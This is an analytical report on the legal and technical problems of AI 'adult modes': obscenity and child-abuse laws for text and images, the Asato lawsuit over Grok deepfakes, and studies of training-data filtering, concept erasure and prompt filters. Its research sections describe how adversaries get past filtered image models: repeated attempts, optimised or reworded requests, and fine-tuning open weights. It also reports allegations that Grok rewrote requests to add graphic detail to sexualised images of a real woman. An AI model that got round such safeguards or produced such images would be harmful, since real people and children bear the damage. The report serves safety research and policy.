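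Thomas Arthur, a Texan who ran a paid site of stories and some drawings, received by far the harshest sentence, 40 years in prison. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit upheld most of his convictions, including those for stories, but it overturned one because the drawing at issue wasn't obscene, and sent the case back for resentencing.

All four cases concerned stories about child abuse, so they are weak evidence of the legal risk of erotica about adults. A federal prosecutor could in theory bring an obscenity case over it, but a jury would have to find the work patently offensive and without serious value, and American bookshops sell a great deal of explicit fiction.

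The law on text is harder for an AI company to apply than the law on images. Jurors judge offensiveness by the standards of their own community, which may differ from those in the next state. They must also consider the work as a whole, and it isn't obvious what counts as the whole work when a user has chatted with the same character for six months. One abusive scene might be a small part of a long story or its main purpose.

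The penalties and duties are lighter for text. A first offence under section 1462 carries up to five years in prison, while producing or distributing obscene images of minors carries five to 20 years. Online services must also report apparent child pornography to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Because the definition covers only visual material, a story alone doesn't trigger that duty. Investigators found Anderegg through Meta's report to the centre.

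### Countries where a story can be child abuse material

Canada's Criminal Code treats some writing about minors the same way as pictures. Section 163.1 covers text that advocates illegal sexual activity with a person under 18, and text whose "dominant characteristic" is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the text is obscene or that the child exists. The section also covers drawings, because it includes any visual representation of a person "depicted as" under 18.

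The Canadian rule has limits. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possession but made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps for private use. It is doubtful that someone who gets a story from a company's chatbot has created it alone. The Code also allows a defence for art, education and some other legitimate purposes, provided the work poses no undue risk to children. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted the novelist Yvan Godbout, whose horror novel included a scene of child abuse, and held part of the law on written material unconstitutional. Parliament has left the wording in the Code, so a company would be unwise to rely on that ruling outside Quebec.

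Australia's federal Criminal Code is about as broad. Its definition of child abuse material includes material that "describes" a person who is, or is implied to be, under 18 in a sexual context, if reasonable people would find it offensive in all the circumstances. Pictures needn't be realistic. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge upheld a conviction over sexual cartoons of the children from *The Simpsons*.

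In a more recent case, police in New South Wales charged a novelist in 2025 over an erotic book whose main character is 18 but plays the part of a young child. A company that offers erotic role-play with a chatbot there can't assume that requiring every character to be 18 or over will be enough to comply with the law, since users may steer an adult character towards childish behaviour.

British law distinguishes more sharply between media. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers England and Wales, making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child is the same offence as making an indecent photograph. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, so a photorealistic generated picture qualifies whether or not the child exists. The law treats the person shown as a child if that is the main impression the picture gives, even if some physical features are an adult's.

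Drawings come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which bans possession of "prohibited images" of children. An image is prohibited if it is pornographic, and grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and sexual in specified ways. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with ten for making or distributing a pseudo-photograph. A British user therefore commits a more serious offence if the image is photorealistic than if it is a drawing, whereas in Canada the same definition covers both.

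Britain has no equivalent offence for possessing a fictional story about a minor. Prosecutors can still use the Obscene Publications Act 1959 against published text that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. In *R v GS* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that sending explicit messages to one person can count as publication. A separate law bans manuals that give advice on abusing children. In 2009 prosecutors abandoned an obscenity case against a man who had posted a violent sexual story about the pop group Girls Aloud, and few have tried to prosecute fiction since.

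### Real adults who did not consent

The legal gap between text and images is widest for real adults, because the new laws on intimate content concern images. The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act, took effect in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent, subject to conditions such as harm to the person shown. It also covers "digital forgeries", which it defines as pictures a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from authentic ones. The maximum sentence is two years for pictures of adults and three for pictures of minors.

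Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required sites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove a non-consensual intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. X is plainly the kind of service Congress meant to cover. An app that only generates pictures for one user at a time may not be, because it doesn't primarily provide a forum for other people's content.

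The Act also doesn't punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it, such as a student who has a generator undress a photograph of his classmate and shows nobody. He would commit an offence in England and Wales, where it has been illegal since February 2026 to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the offence, and prosecutors don't need to show that he meant to cause distress or share the picture. Sharing such images, or threatening to, was already illegal.

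A purported intimate image must also appear to be a photograph or film of the person, so a cartoon of the same classmate or a story about her falls outside the definition. She would have to rely on laws against harassment or malicious messages, which generally apply when somebody sends or publishes the material. In the United States she might also sue for defamation, but only if readers would take the story as a statement of fact.

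British ministers have targeted tools as well as users. The Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making or supplying image generators optimised for CSAM, and in December 2025 the government announced a ban on nudification tools, software built to undress people in photographs. Neither measure fits a general-purpose generator very well, because it has many other uses. Ministers can bring parts of a new Act into force on different dates, so a company has to check whether each offence has taken effect.

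The European Union's approach affects general products more directly. From December 2, 2026, an amendment to its AI Act bans AI systems for making non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM. In the version the European Parliament adopted in March, the ban on intimate imagery didn't apply to systems with effective measures to stop users from making it. If regulators take the same approach, a company's legal position in Europe will depend partly on how well its filters work. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

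Under a 2024 directive on violence against women, EU countries also have until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. A 2011 directive already requires them to criminalise realistic sexual images of children, with some room for exceptions, but leaves written fiction to national law.

These are the main rules by jurisdiction, for sexual content in each medium.

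| Jurisdiction and person shown | Text | Drawn image | Photorealistic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: minor | Illegal to distribute if obscene | Illegal to make, distribute or receive if obscene | Illegal if it uses a real child or an identifiable child's likeness; if the child is invented, illegal to make or distribute when obscene |
| United States: real adult, no consent | No specific federal offence | Outside the Take It Down Act unless it could pass as authentic | Illegal to publish; platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |
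| Canada: minor | Illegal if it mainly describes illegal sexual activity for a sexual purpose, or advocates it | Illegal | Illegal |
| Australia: minor | Illegal if reasonable people would find it offensive | Illegal on the same test | Illegal on the same test |
| England and Wales: minor | No general ban on fiction; publication can be obscene | Illegal to possess if pornographic and obscene | Illegal, on the same terms as a photograph |
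| England and Wales: real adult, no consent | No specific offence; harassment law may apply | Outside the creation offence unless it looks like a photograph | Illegal to create, request or share |
| European Union: minor | Left to national law | Left to national law unless realistic | Countries must ban it, with some exceptions; ban on AI systems for making it |
| European Union: real adult, no consent | Left to national law | Mostly left to national law | Ban on AI systems for making it; countries must criminalise harmful publication by June 2027 |

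An AI company usually serves all these places with one model. If its rules follow only American law on text, it may offer Canadians and Australians stories that are illegal where they live. The simplest answer is to refuse all sexual content about minors in both media, as OpenAI's Model Spec requires. This excludes little of the erotica a company would otherwise allow, though it will block some serious fiction about abuse. Sexual content about real adults is harder to handle because its legality depends on consent that the product can't verify.

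### Who is liable for the output

Users are the easiest to hold responsible, since they choose what to ask for. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and of using AI to produce obscene images. According to the Justice Department (2026), he used an image-generation website to depict female celebrities as minors. AI companies have also begun to pursue users. In July xAI sued a man it accused of misusing Grok to create CSAM, according to the Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit*.

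Holding the company responsible is harder. In the United States, much depends on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from most lawsuits over information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory story on a forum, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum. The protection doesn't extend to content that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

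A generated picture or paragraph fits awkwardly into this scheme. A company can argue that the user supplied the idea and that its model is a tool, like a word processor. The opposite argument seems stronger, because a user who types a sentence hasn't provided the thousand words or the finished picture that comes back. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, remarking that AI output goes beyond selecting other people's content, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. An uploaded photograph complicates it a little further, because the company's model adds nudity to a face the user provided.

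Section 230 does not distinguish between text and images. It also gives no protection from federal criminal law, expressly including the obscenity and child exploitation statutes. The uncertainty therefore concerns lawsuits by victims and cases under state law, such as the consumer protection suits that Virginia and Oregon brought over Grok in November 2026.

A case about text suggests that a company may be liable for its product's design even without a ruling on section 230. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company, its founders and Google. Dinçer (2025) reported in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that a federal judge in Florida let nearly all the claims proceed. The judge treated the chatbot platform as a product that could be defective and rejected the companies' free-speech defence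 at that stage. Dinçer works for an organisation that helped bring the case. The ruling was an early one by a single trial judge, and no appeals court reviewed it because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Still, a company that limits its adult mode to text can't rely on free-speech law to defeat every claim.

### Jess Asato's case and the "obviously fictitious" defence

Jess Asato's lawsuit against xAI in London is currently the clearest test of a developer's liability for images. Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, sued in June 2026 after Grok users made sexualised images of her, including a video that showed someone preparing her for a sexual assault. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026) calls it the first claim in English law against the generation of deepfakes. She claims that xAI misused her private information and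 breached data protection law through the way it designed and trained Grok, rather than relying on the new criminal offence.

The company, which SpaceX acquired and later renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, filed its defence on October 29. According to the Hindustan Times, it says it removed the images that broke its terms, including that video. It argues that reasonable people would see the remaining images as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says among other things that it didn't determine what users typed.

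The privacy argument has some merit. A picture that nobody believes is real discloses no fact about Asato's body or sex life, and English privacy law developed around the disclosure of such facts. A court that accepted every claim over an invented image might also threaten satire, which often puts politicians in absurd and degrading scenes.

But in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006) the English Court of Appeal held that a person can sue over private information whether it is true or false. The defence also assumes that the harm comes from viewers believing the pictures are real, but the woman in Flynn's interviews felt violated by pictures she knew were fake. And the company can't assume that viewers would spot the fakes, given Kramer's results with familiar faces, though an implausible scene may show that a picture is fake.

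The argument about users' prompts looks weaker on the facts that Asato alleges. She says the company has admitted that its system rewrote users' requests to add graphic details, and published the results from an account it controls. If the court agrees, the company did more than carry out users' instructions. NDTV's *UK Lawmaker Seeks Order To Stop Grok From Generating Sexualised Images* adds that her lawyers cite internal instructions to Grok that placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. They also acknowledge that no court has applied privacy and data protection law to an AI developer in this way.

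The outcome could also affect text. If the court accepts that obvious fiction can't breach privacy, a company that offers only text has a good defence to the same kind of claim, because readers nearly always recognise an erotic story as invented. If the court rejects that principle, a person who features in a sexual story might also try to sue the developer of the model that generated it, though she would still have to show that the story used private information or personal data about her.

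Besides damages, Asato is seeking an order that would require "effective and permanent technical measures" to ensure that Grok can't create manipulated images of her. The company says she isn't entitled to such an order. To comply, it would have to build a generator that can't combine her face with a sexual scene, or a filter that catches every attempt.

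## Checking what the model can combine from its training data

It is hard to build an image generator that can't put Asato's face into a sexual scene, because image generators combine concepts they learned separately. A model that learned what faces look like from some pictures and what beaches look like from others can draw a person on a beach she never visited. The composition problem arises from the same ability, since a model that learned faces and sexual content separately can combine them even if no training image showed both.

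For an adult mode, the most serious combination is a child in a sexual scene. A general image generator can draw children because they appear in family photographs, advertisements and school websites. It may be poor at drawing explicit sex if its developer kept such pictures out of the training data. A developer who wants good sexual images of adults has to train the model on explicit pictures, and nothing in ordinary training restricts what it learns from them to adults. The model may then be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

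Real adults face the same problem, and removing images from the training data protects them less than it protects children. A model can combine clothed photographs of a celebrity with pornography made by consenting performers, and both are ordinary training material. A developer can try to remove all images of children, but can't remove every adult face from the data for a model that is supposed to draw people.

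### An experiment with coloured shapes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied the problem with pictures simple enough to control completely. Each picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, which makes eight possible kinds. The researchers trained diffusion models only on large red circles and the three kinds that differed from them in one attribute. Then they asked the models for the other four kinds.

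The models learned to draw those too. They first learned the shapes that differ from a training example in only one attribute, after about 20 passes through the data. The small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at least two attributes, appeared quite suddenly after about 40 passes.

The improvement is sudden because the researchers scored the models by multiplying the probabilities of getting the size, colour and shape right. A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if all three are. The models learned colour last. Suppose a model gets shape and size right 95% of the time but colour only 10% of the time. Its score for the combination is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 9%. If colour then improves to 95%, the score jumps to 86%, even though the model is no better at shape or size.

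Okawa and colleagues also give a more general version. If a model has a probability *p* of learning an ability at each training step, its chance of having learned that ability after *t* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*. A combination of *n* such abilities requires all of them, so the chance that the model can produce it is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. With three abilities, a 50% chance of each gives a 12.5% chance of all three, while a 90% chance of each gives 73%.

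This suggests that a general image generator may fail to produce the forbidden combination mainly because it has weak knowledge of sexual content. Training it on adult material for an adult mode would remove that obstacle. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, 2023) gives some support for this worry. It describes how open-source developers made AI-generated adult content increasingly realistic, and how other people then used the same models and techniques to produce CSAM.

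Images of shapes are very different from images of people, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. They repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes, and the pattern partly held. But composition sometimes fails. When they asked Stable Diffusion for pandas in unusual colours, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. In another test with shapes, where the training examples tied the attributes together, a model kept drawing triangles when asked for circles, even after further training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will or won't manage any particular combination.

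### Removing the abuse images themselves

The least controversial safeguard is to remove CSAM from the training data. Until late 2023, it wasn't clear how much CSAM the data contained. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) then reported finding it in LAION-5B, a public index of about 5.8 billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators.

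Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory relied largely on hashing, which turns each image into a short digital fingerprint that software can compare with those of known abuse images. According to IT World Canada, the researchers didn't view the material themselves, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that they found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which were confirmed. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) says thousands more likely remained, since the team had checked only a subset of the files.

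Even 3,000 images would be only about one in two million in the dataset. The Stanford group nevertheless thought they probably influenced what models could generate, and noted that some victims appeared in the data repeatedly, Fortune (2023) reported. In a passage quoted by TheBlaze, Thiel writes that his earlier work had assumed models made CSAM by combining a child with an explicit act, and hadn't considered that they might have learned from CSAM directly. The same model can do both, and it is hard to tell from the outside which one explains a given picture.

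LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline and republished it in 2024 with thousands of links removed. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before using it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Removing the links did not change models that developers had already trained on the old index, or copies that people had already downloaded.

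Hashing can only find images that somebody has already identified. Developers can add classifiers to look for new ones, but *Safety by Design* (2025), from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, cautions that generic filters for adult content may miss signals specific to child abuse. It also says that removing CSAM "isn't enough", because a model can still combine harmless pictures of children with adult sexual content. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes removing abuse material as a step to keep the model from developing the capability. If composition works as Okawa's experiment suggests, that step can't be sufficient for an image generator that also learns from adult pornography.

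### Keeping children and sexual content apart

A more ambitious safeguard is to avoid putting pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same training set. Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, included this in a set of principles in April 2024. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists the ten original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, joined later. xAI isn't among the 11 companies.

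The companies agreed to a loose general principle, which is to "address the risk" of having both kinds of material in training data for images, video and audio. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) makes a more detailed recommendation that developers use their best efforts to keep the two apart, but it applies only to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Stability AI goes further in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, promising to separate the two in training data for all its image, video and audio models, whether or not they are open.

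It is difficult to tell how far companies have done this. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects progress reports from the signatories, but Thorn did not audit them. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, says it detects sexual content and separates it from depictions of children. It reports about 95% accuracy for its sexual content detector and says its age estimation tools generally perform worse. Google and Meta describe removing CSAM from their training data, but their entries on that subject don't mention separating depictions of children from adult sexual content. Several other signatories had little to separate. Anthropic, for example, said that in the period covered it had trained no models that produce images, video or audio.

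A company that allows no sexual images can easily follow the principle by removing sexual content from its training data. Mistral AI says it removes all nudity from its image data. A developer offering an adult mode can't do this, because the model needs to learn what sex between adults looks like. The developer has to remove nearly all images of children instead, including paintings and holiday photos.

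### Can a developer find every child in a dataset?

The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), which a leading computer security conference accepted for 2026. Concept filtering means removing every training example that shows a chosen concept, so that the model does not learn it. The researchers filtered out children because "child" is more clearly defined than "sexually explicit conduct". Removing all people would be safer still. An earlier team did that with a model called GLIDE and couldn't get it to draw anybody, but few customers want a generator that can't draw people.

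Finding every image of a child by hand among billions of images would cost too much, so Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods that a developer could use to filter them out. Some estimated the ages of faces, some asked an AI model whether a picture contained a child, and others searched the captions for words that suggested one. The researchers tested the methods on pictures that human annotators had already labelled.

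The best method combined a model that analyzes the picture with a search of the caption. It found 93.9% of the pictures with children in them, but also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without children. Crude caption searches caused some of these mistakes. For instance, a search for "brat" also matches "celebration". The picture model on its own flagged 10.9% of the pictures without children, but found only 87.9% of those with children.

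A method that detects 93.9% of children still misses many in a large dataset. The researchers used this method on CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million images, and estimated that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained. On LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million images of people, the same method found 87.3% of the children and missed about 519,000. A more accurate method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run on that collection. The researchers expect filtering to miss millions of children in the billions of images used to train a commercial generator.

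The researchers estimate that filtering reduced the share of CC3M images showing children from about 7% to 0.6%. Okawa's team had found that a model sometimes needs a minimum number of examples to learn an attribute at all, and suggested that imperfect filtering might therefore be enough. It is an open question whether 0.6% is low enough to keep a model from learning to depict children.

### What the filtered models could still draw

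Creţu and colleagues answered this question by training image generators from scratch, with and without the filter. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the training pictures, so that any difference would come from filtering out pictures of children.

The researchers tried to generate images of a child wearing glasses, because producing CSAM to test for it directly would be illegal and wrong. Glasses stood in for sexual conduct because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child. Paid raters said how confident they were that each image showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

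The experiment uses a definition of security that the researchers adapted from cryptography and framed as a game. An adversary may alter the model, if he has the necessary access, and then chooses what to ask for. He wins if the model generates the picture he wanted. His requirements can include a particular age, a photorealistic style or the likeness of a particular child. Ideally a model would be secure against every adversary, but nobody can test every possible request. The researchers therefore ask how many attempts an adversary needs for a 95% chance of winning, and whether those attempts would take unreasonably long.

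Let *r* be the chance that a single attempt produces an image of a child wearing glasses. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. The filtered model was trained on CC3M after its developers tried to remove every image of a child. With ordinary requests, it needed 12 attempts to reach a 95% chance of success, so (1 − *r*)^12 is about 0.05, 1 − *r* is about 0.78, and *r* is about 22%.

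The model trained on the larger LAION-Face collection needed nine attempts. An automated search for better requests reduced the number to nine for CC3M and seven for LAION-Face. Seven attempts correspond to a success rate of about 35%. Filtering made the task harder, but only by a few attempts.

For comparison, the researchers mention that a developer might want an adversary to need 20 years. At ten seconds per attempt, the adversary could make about 63 million attempts in that time. To keep the adversary's chance of success below 95%, the developer would have to reduce *r* to about one in 21 million.

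Filtering had a clearer effect on age. Raters judged the children in the unfiltered models' images to be between seven and eight years old on average, and those in the filtered models' images to be around 15. After allowing for differences in style and quality, the gap was roughly six to eight years. This is a benefit if it makes sexual images of young children harder to produce. But it also brings the apparent ages closer to the point where people find it hardest to tell a minor from an adult, and an adult mode depends on telling them apart.

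### Who can alter the model

The results so far apply to a hosted product, where users can send requests but can't change the weights. With an open model, anyone can continue the training. After Creţu and colleagues trained the filtered models further on pictures of children, the CC3M model needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The generated children looked only about three years older than those from the unfiltered models.

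Even a perfect filter would have made little difference. The researchers tested this with Sprigatito, a cartoon cat from the Pokémon series that first appeared after an early version of Stable Diffusion was trained. The model couldn't have seen the character, and none of their requests produced it. After they trained the model further on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. The researchers conclude that filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

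They also adapted models to reproduce three particular children, all actors who became famous after the training data was collected. Filtering made no significant difference to how confident raters were that a picture showed the right child, or that the child was wearing glasses. This result is tentative because only five members of the team rated the pictures. The researchers thought it unethical to show them to outsiders without the children's consent.

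The experiment is still relevant to uploaded photos. The child's appearance came from pictures the researchers supplied, and what the model had previously learned about children hardly mattered. An ordinary photo edit also starts from a picture the user supplies. Creţu and colleagues did not test editing, but their result is a reason to doubt that filtering the training data would do much to protect a child whose photo someone uploads.

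### The costs and limits of filtering

Removing children from the training data also changes how a model draws other things. On LAION-Face, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds with people in them contain children. Its pictures of women and mothers more often looked like paintings than photographs, and mothers looked older. A filter with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems, but on CC3M it caused new ones. Worse playgrounds don't matter in a generator that only makes adult images, but a general-purpose one has to be able to draw scenes such as a family at breakfast.

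The largest uncertainty in the study is its use of glasses as a stand-in. Adding glasses to a face is a much smaller change than a sexual scene, which alters the whole picture, and in most of the test pictures the child's body was either clothed or out of view. Some of the leftover training pictures may also have shown children wearing glasses, in which case the model didn't have to combine anything. The figure of seven to 12 attempts is therefore not an estimate for CSAM. The real number could be much higher, and for some models the combination might not work at all.

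Creţu and colleagues worked with an older model design and far less data than a commercial developer would have, and they expect larger models to combine concepts more easily. They also tested filtering on its own, whereas a hosted product would add checks on requests and finished pictures. They leave open how much filtering and these checks would achieve together.

A developer can't directly test whether its image generator can produce CSAM. OpenAI notes that American law prohibits testing models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. As a lawful substitute, Thorn suggests checking separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic images of children. If it does both well and is generally good at combining concepts, it may well be able to produce CSAM. By that standard, almost any general-purpose generator with a good adult mode would be a concern.

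### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove a concept from a finished model instead. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 methods of suppressing nudity, violence and horror. One is to clean the data and retrain. Most of the others adjust the weights of a finished model to steer it away from the concept. A few leave the weights unchanged and steer the model only while it is generating a picture.

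Steering during generation takes little computing power, but the researchers warn that users might easily get around it. Erasure methods hold up better if the developer trains the model against deliberate attempts to bring the concept back. But the methods that erased concepts more thoroughly often made the model's pictures worse in general.

These methods suit a company that wants no sexual images. A company with an adult mode can't erase nudity, so it would have to erase children, or just the combination of children and sex. Chen's team tested neither. Some of the methods need only a written description of what to remove, so a developer could try to erase the combination without handling any illegal pictures. But it would face the same legal obstacle as before, because it couldn't lawfully check the result by trying to generate the forbidden picture.

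The Sprigatito experiment gives another reason for caution with open models. If further training can teach a model a character it has never seen, it can probably also restore a concept that a developer has suppressed. Erasure is more promising for a hosted generator because users can't retrain the model, but the erasure still has to withstand whatever they ask for.

### Do text models have the same problem?

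Language models combine concepts at least as readily as image generators do. A chatbot can write a sonnet about tax law even if its training data contained none. If it can write about children and can write erotica, it can very probably write sexual content about children. The Next Web reported that models trained on sexual material for OpenAI's abandoned adult mode also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality. This is consistent with models combining concepts, though the training material may have contained such scenes. OpenAI says that some users have tried to get ChatGPT to write stories in which minors are sexually abused, and that it bans the accounts it catches.

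Filtering is also less practical for text. Children appear in novels, news reports, medical advice and court judgments, and a chatbot trained without any text about them would be no use to a parent or a teacher. The 2024 principle on separating training data covers images, video and audio but not text. A year later, Thorn called for more companies to address composition "across all modalities, not just audiovisual".

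Text and image models are alike in what they can combine from their training data. The risk differs partly because a chatbot can learn to refuse requests, while a model that only makes pictures can't. Gaps in an image generator's knowledge therefore matter more as a safeguard, and an adult mode that fills one of those gaps removes more protection.

The rest of the difference comes from what the model generates and its legal status. A story that gets past the safeguards may still be illegal, depending on the country, but a photorealistic picture that does so may be CSAM that the company has produced on its own servers. Thorn recommends separating the training data partly because a model might otherwise produce such material even in response to an innocent request.

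The law also affects how well a company can test each medium before release. An American developer can probably have its staff ask a chatbot for the forbidden stories, read what comes back and measure how often it refuses, provided its lawyers are satisfied that this doesn't break obscenity law. It can repeat the test after every change to the model. With images, it has to test with stand-ins such as glasses, so its first direct evidence that the safeguards have failed may be a picture a user has made.

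## Measuring how reliably text and images can be filtered

Filters check requests and finished outputs, so they can stop a forbidden picture regardless of how the generator learned to make it. How well they work depends heavily on what else the company permits.

Under a ban on all nudity, a single good nudity detector can block most sexual images of minors and real people because it blocks nearly all sexual images. It blocks nudes whether they show a minor, a real actress or an invented adult, so nobody has to work out how old the person looks or who they are. The detector will miss some sexualised pictures without nudity, such as a photo of a colleague edited to put her in a bikini.

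Once a company allows adult nudity, detecting nudity is no longer enough to decide whether to block an image. The system also has to judge whether the person shown is an adult, whether they are real and, if so, whether they consented to the image. It can only estimate age from appearance. It can compare a face with those of celebrities, but not with those of all private individuals, such as users' classmates. Consent isn't visible in an image, so no developer can train a detector to find it.

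An adult mode also depends on judging age correctly. If the system mistakes a 16-year-old for a 20-year-old, it lets through a nude image that a ban on all nudity would have blocked.

Permitting erotica also makes text harder to filter, because the filter has to distinguish stories about adults from stories about minors, and invented people from real ones. But names and ages often appear in the text.

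Strict filters can work well while a generator bans adult content. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested several generators with requests meant to produce sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe images. On one set of requests, an open model called FLUX.1-schnell produced unsafe images 49% of the time, compared with 4% for DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI generator. The researchers attribute DALL·E 2's low rate largely to built-in filters that reject many requests before generating an image. Both figures are approximate because an automatic classifier scored the images, but the gap is large. A company that wants to sell explicit pictures would have to loosen such filters.

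### Checking the request

The check that takes the least computation runs before generation, when the system has only the user's words. Text and image products both use this check, so image products have to deal with the ambiguities of language as well as those of pictures.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven request filters, including commercial services from OpenAI and Microsoft. The test for sexual content mixed 100 requests for sexual images with 100 harmless captions of everyday photographs. The filters classified between 50.5% and 63.5% of these correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

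OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text and images for each of several kinds of harmful content, was right 58% of the time when telling sexual requests from harmless captions. If it wrongly flagged none of the captions, it caught only 16 of the 100 sexual requests. Its scores separated the two much better than its decisions did. Given one sexual request and one harmless caption, it scored the request higher about 87% of the time. Its usual threshold for flagging content was therefore probably too high for this task.

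With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the sexual requests, OpenAI's service would also have flagged 44% of the harmless captions. The best of the seven on this measure, a research system called GuardT2I, would have flagged 36%.

These results probably overstate how well the filters would work in an adult mode. Yang's team tested whether the filters could tell sexual requests from captions of ordinary photographs, and every sexual request was supposed to be blocked. An adult mode needs a filter that can tell permitted sexual requests from forbidden ones, and the two may be identical, as with the woman and the former boyfriend who upload the same holiday photograph.

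Yang and colleagues propose a check that runs while the picture is forming. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, and that prediction depends on the user's request. They trained a small classifier on these predictions. It gives a result at the fifth of 50 steps, so the product can stop before much of the picture has formed.

This classifier was right 89.5% of the time on sexual requests and harmless captions, and about 94% of the time when the requests included ones worded to get past filters. Versions of Stable Diffusion that developers had altered to suppress nudity, a method called concept erasure, still produced it for 42% to 76% of the sexual requests, compared with 12% for the classifier.

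The method has only been shown to work on older versions of Stable Diffusion, though. Catching 95% of sexual requests would also mean flagging 26% of the harmless captions. An adult mode depends on telling similar kinds of forbidden content apart, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Refusals by the model itself

Unlike a model that only makes pictures, a chatbot can refuse a request. It can also base its decision on the whole conversation, whereas a separate filter may process only the latest message. Refusal is therefore more useful for text than any request filter, though a company has to weaken it to permit any erotica.

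Some newer image generators complicate the contrast between text and image models because they handle language and images in one system. Leng and colleagues compared five of these models with two diffusion models and found that the newer ones generally made more unsafe images. On one set of detailed requests, the newer models made unsafe images between 30% and 61% of the time on average, compared with 20% and 28% for the diffusion models.

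The researchers think the newer models understood the requests better. On a separate set of complicated requests, the diffusion models garbled between 66% and 80% of their pictures, while no newer model garbled more than 5.5%. A classifier nearly always labels a garbled picture safe, so the older models appeared safer partly because they failed to produce coherent pictures. When the researchers translated unsafe requests into Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe images because they couldn't follow the instructions, while newer models still produced some.

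A developer who upgrades its generator may therefore also need a better filter, one that works in every language the new model can interpret. But a model that can interpret a request well enough to draw it might also be trained to refuse it, as chatbots are. Leng's team tested what the models would produce without added safeguards, so the experiment doesn't show how much refusal training would help.

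### Matching against known files

Hash matching makes few mistakes and works well on uploads. It can catch someone who asks a chatbot to describe or edit an image that investigators have already catalogued.

Hash matching checks a picture's fingerprint against a list of known images, so it can't catch a newly generated picture. Someone has to see the picture and report it before its fingerprint can be added to a list. Other services can then block copies, which helps the person shown, but the generator can still make new pictures of her.

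Text has no real equivalent. A company could check text against passages from known abusive stories, but a chatbot can write the same scene in many different ways.

### Checking the finished picture

A check on the finished picture uses better evidence than a check on the request, because it examines what the generator produced. These checks vary widely in accuracy.

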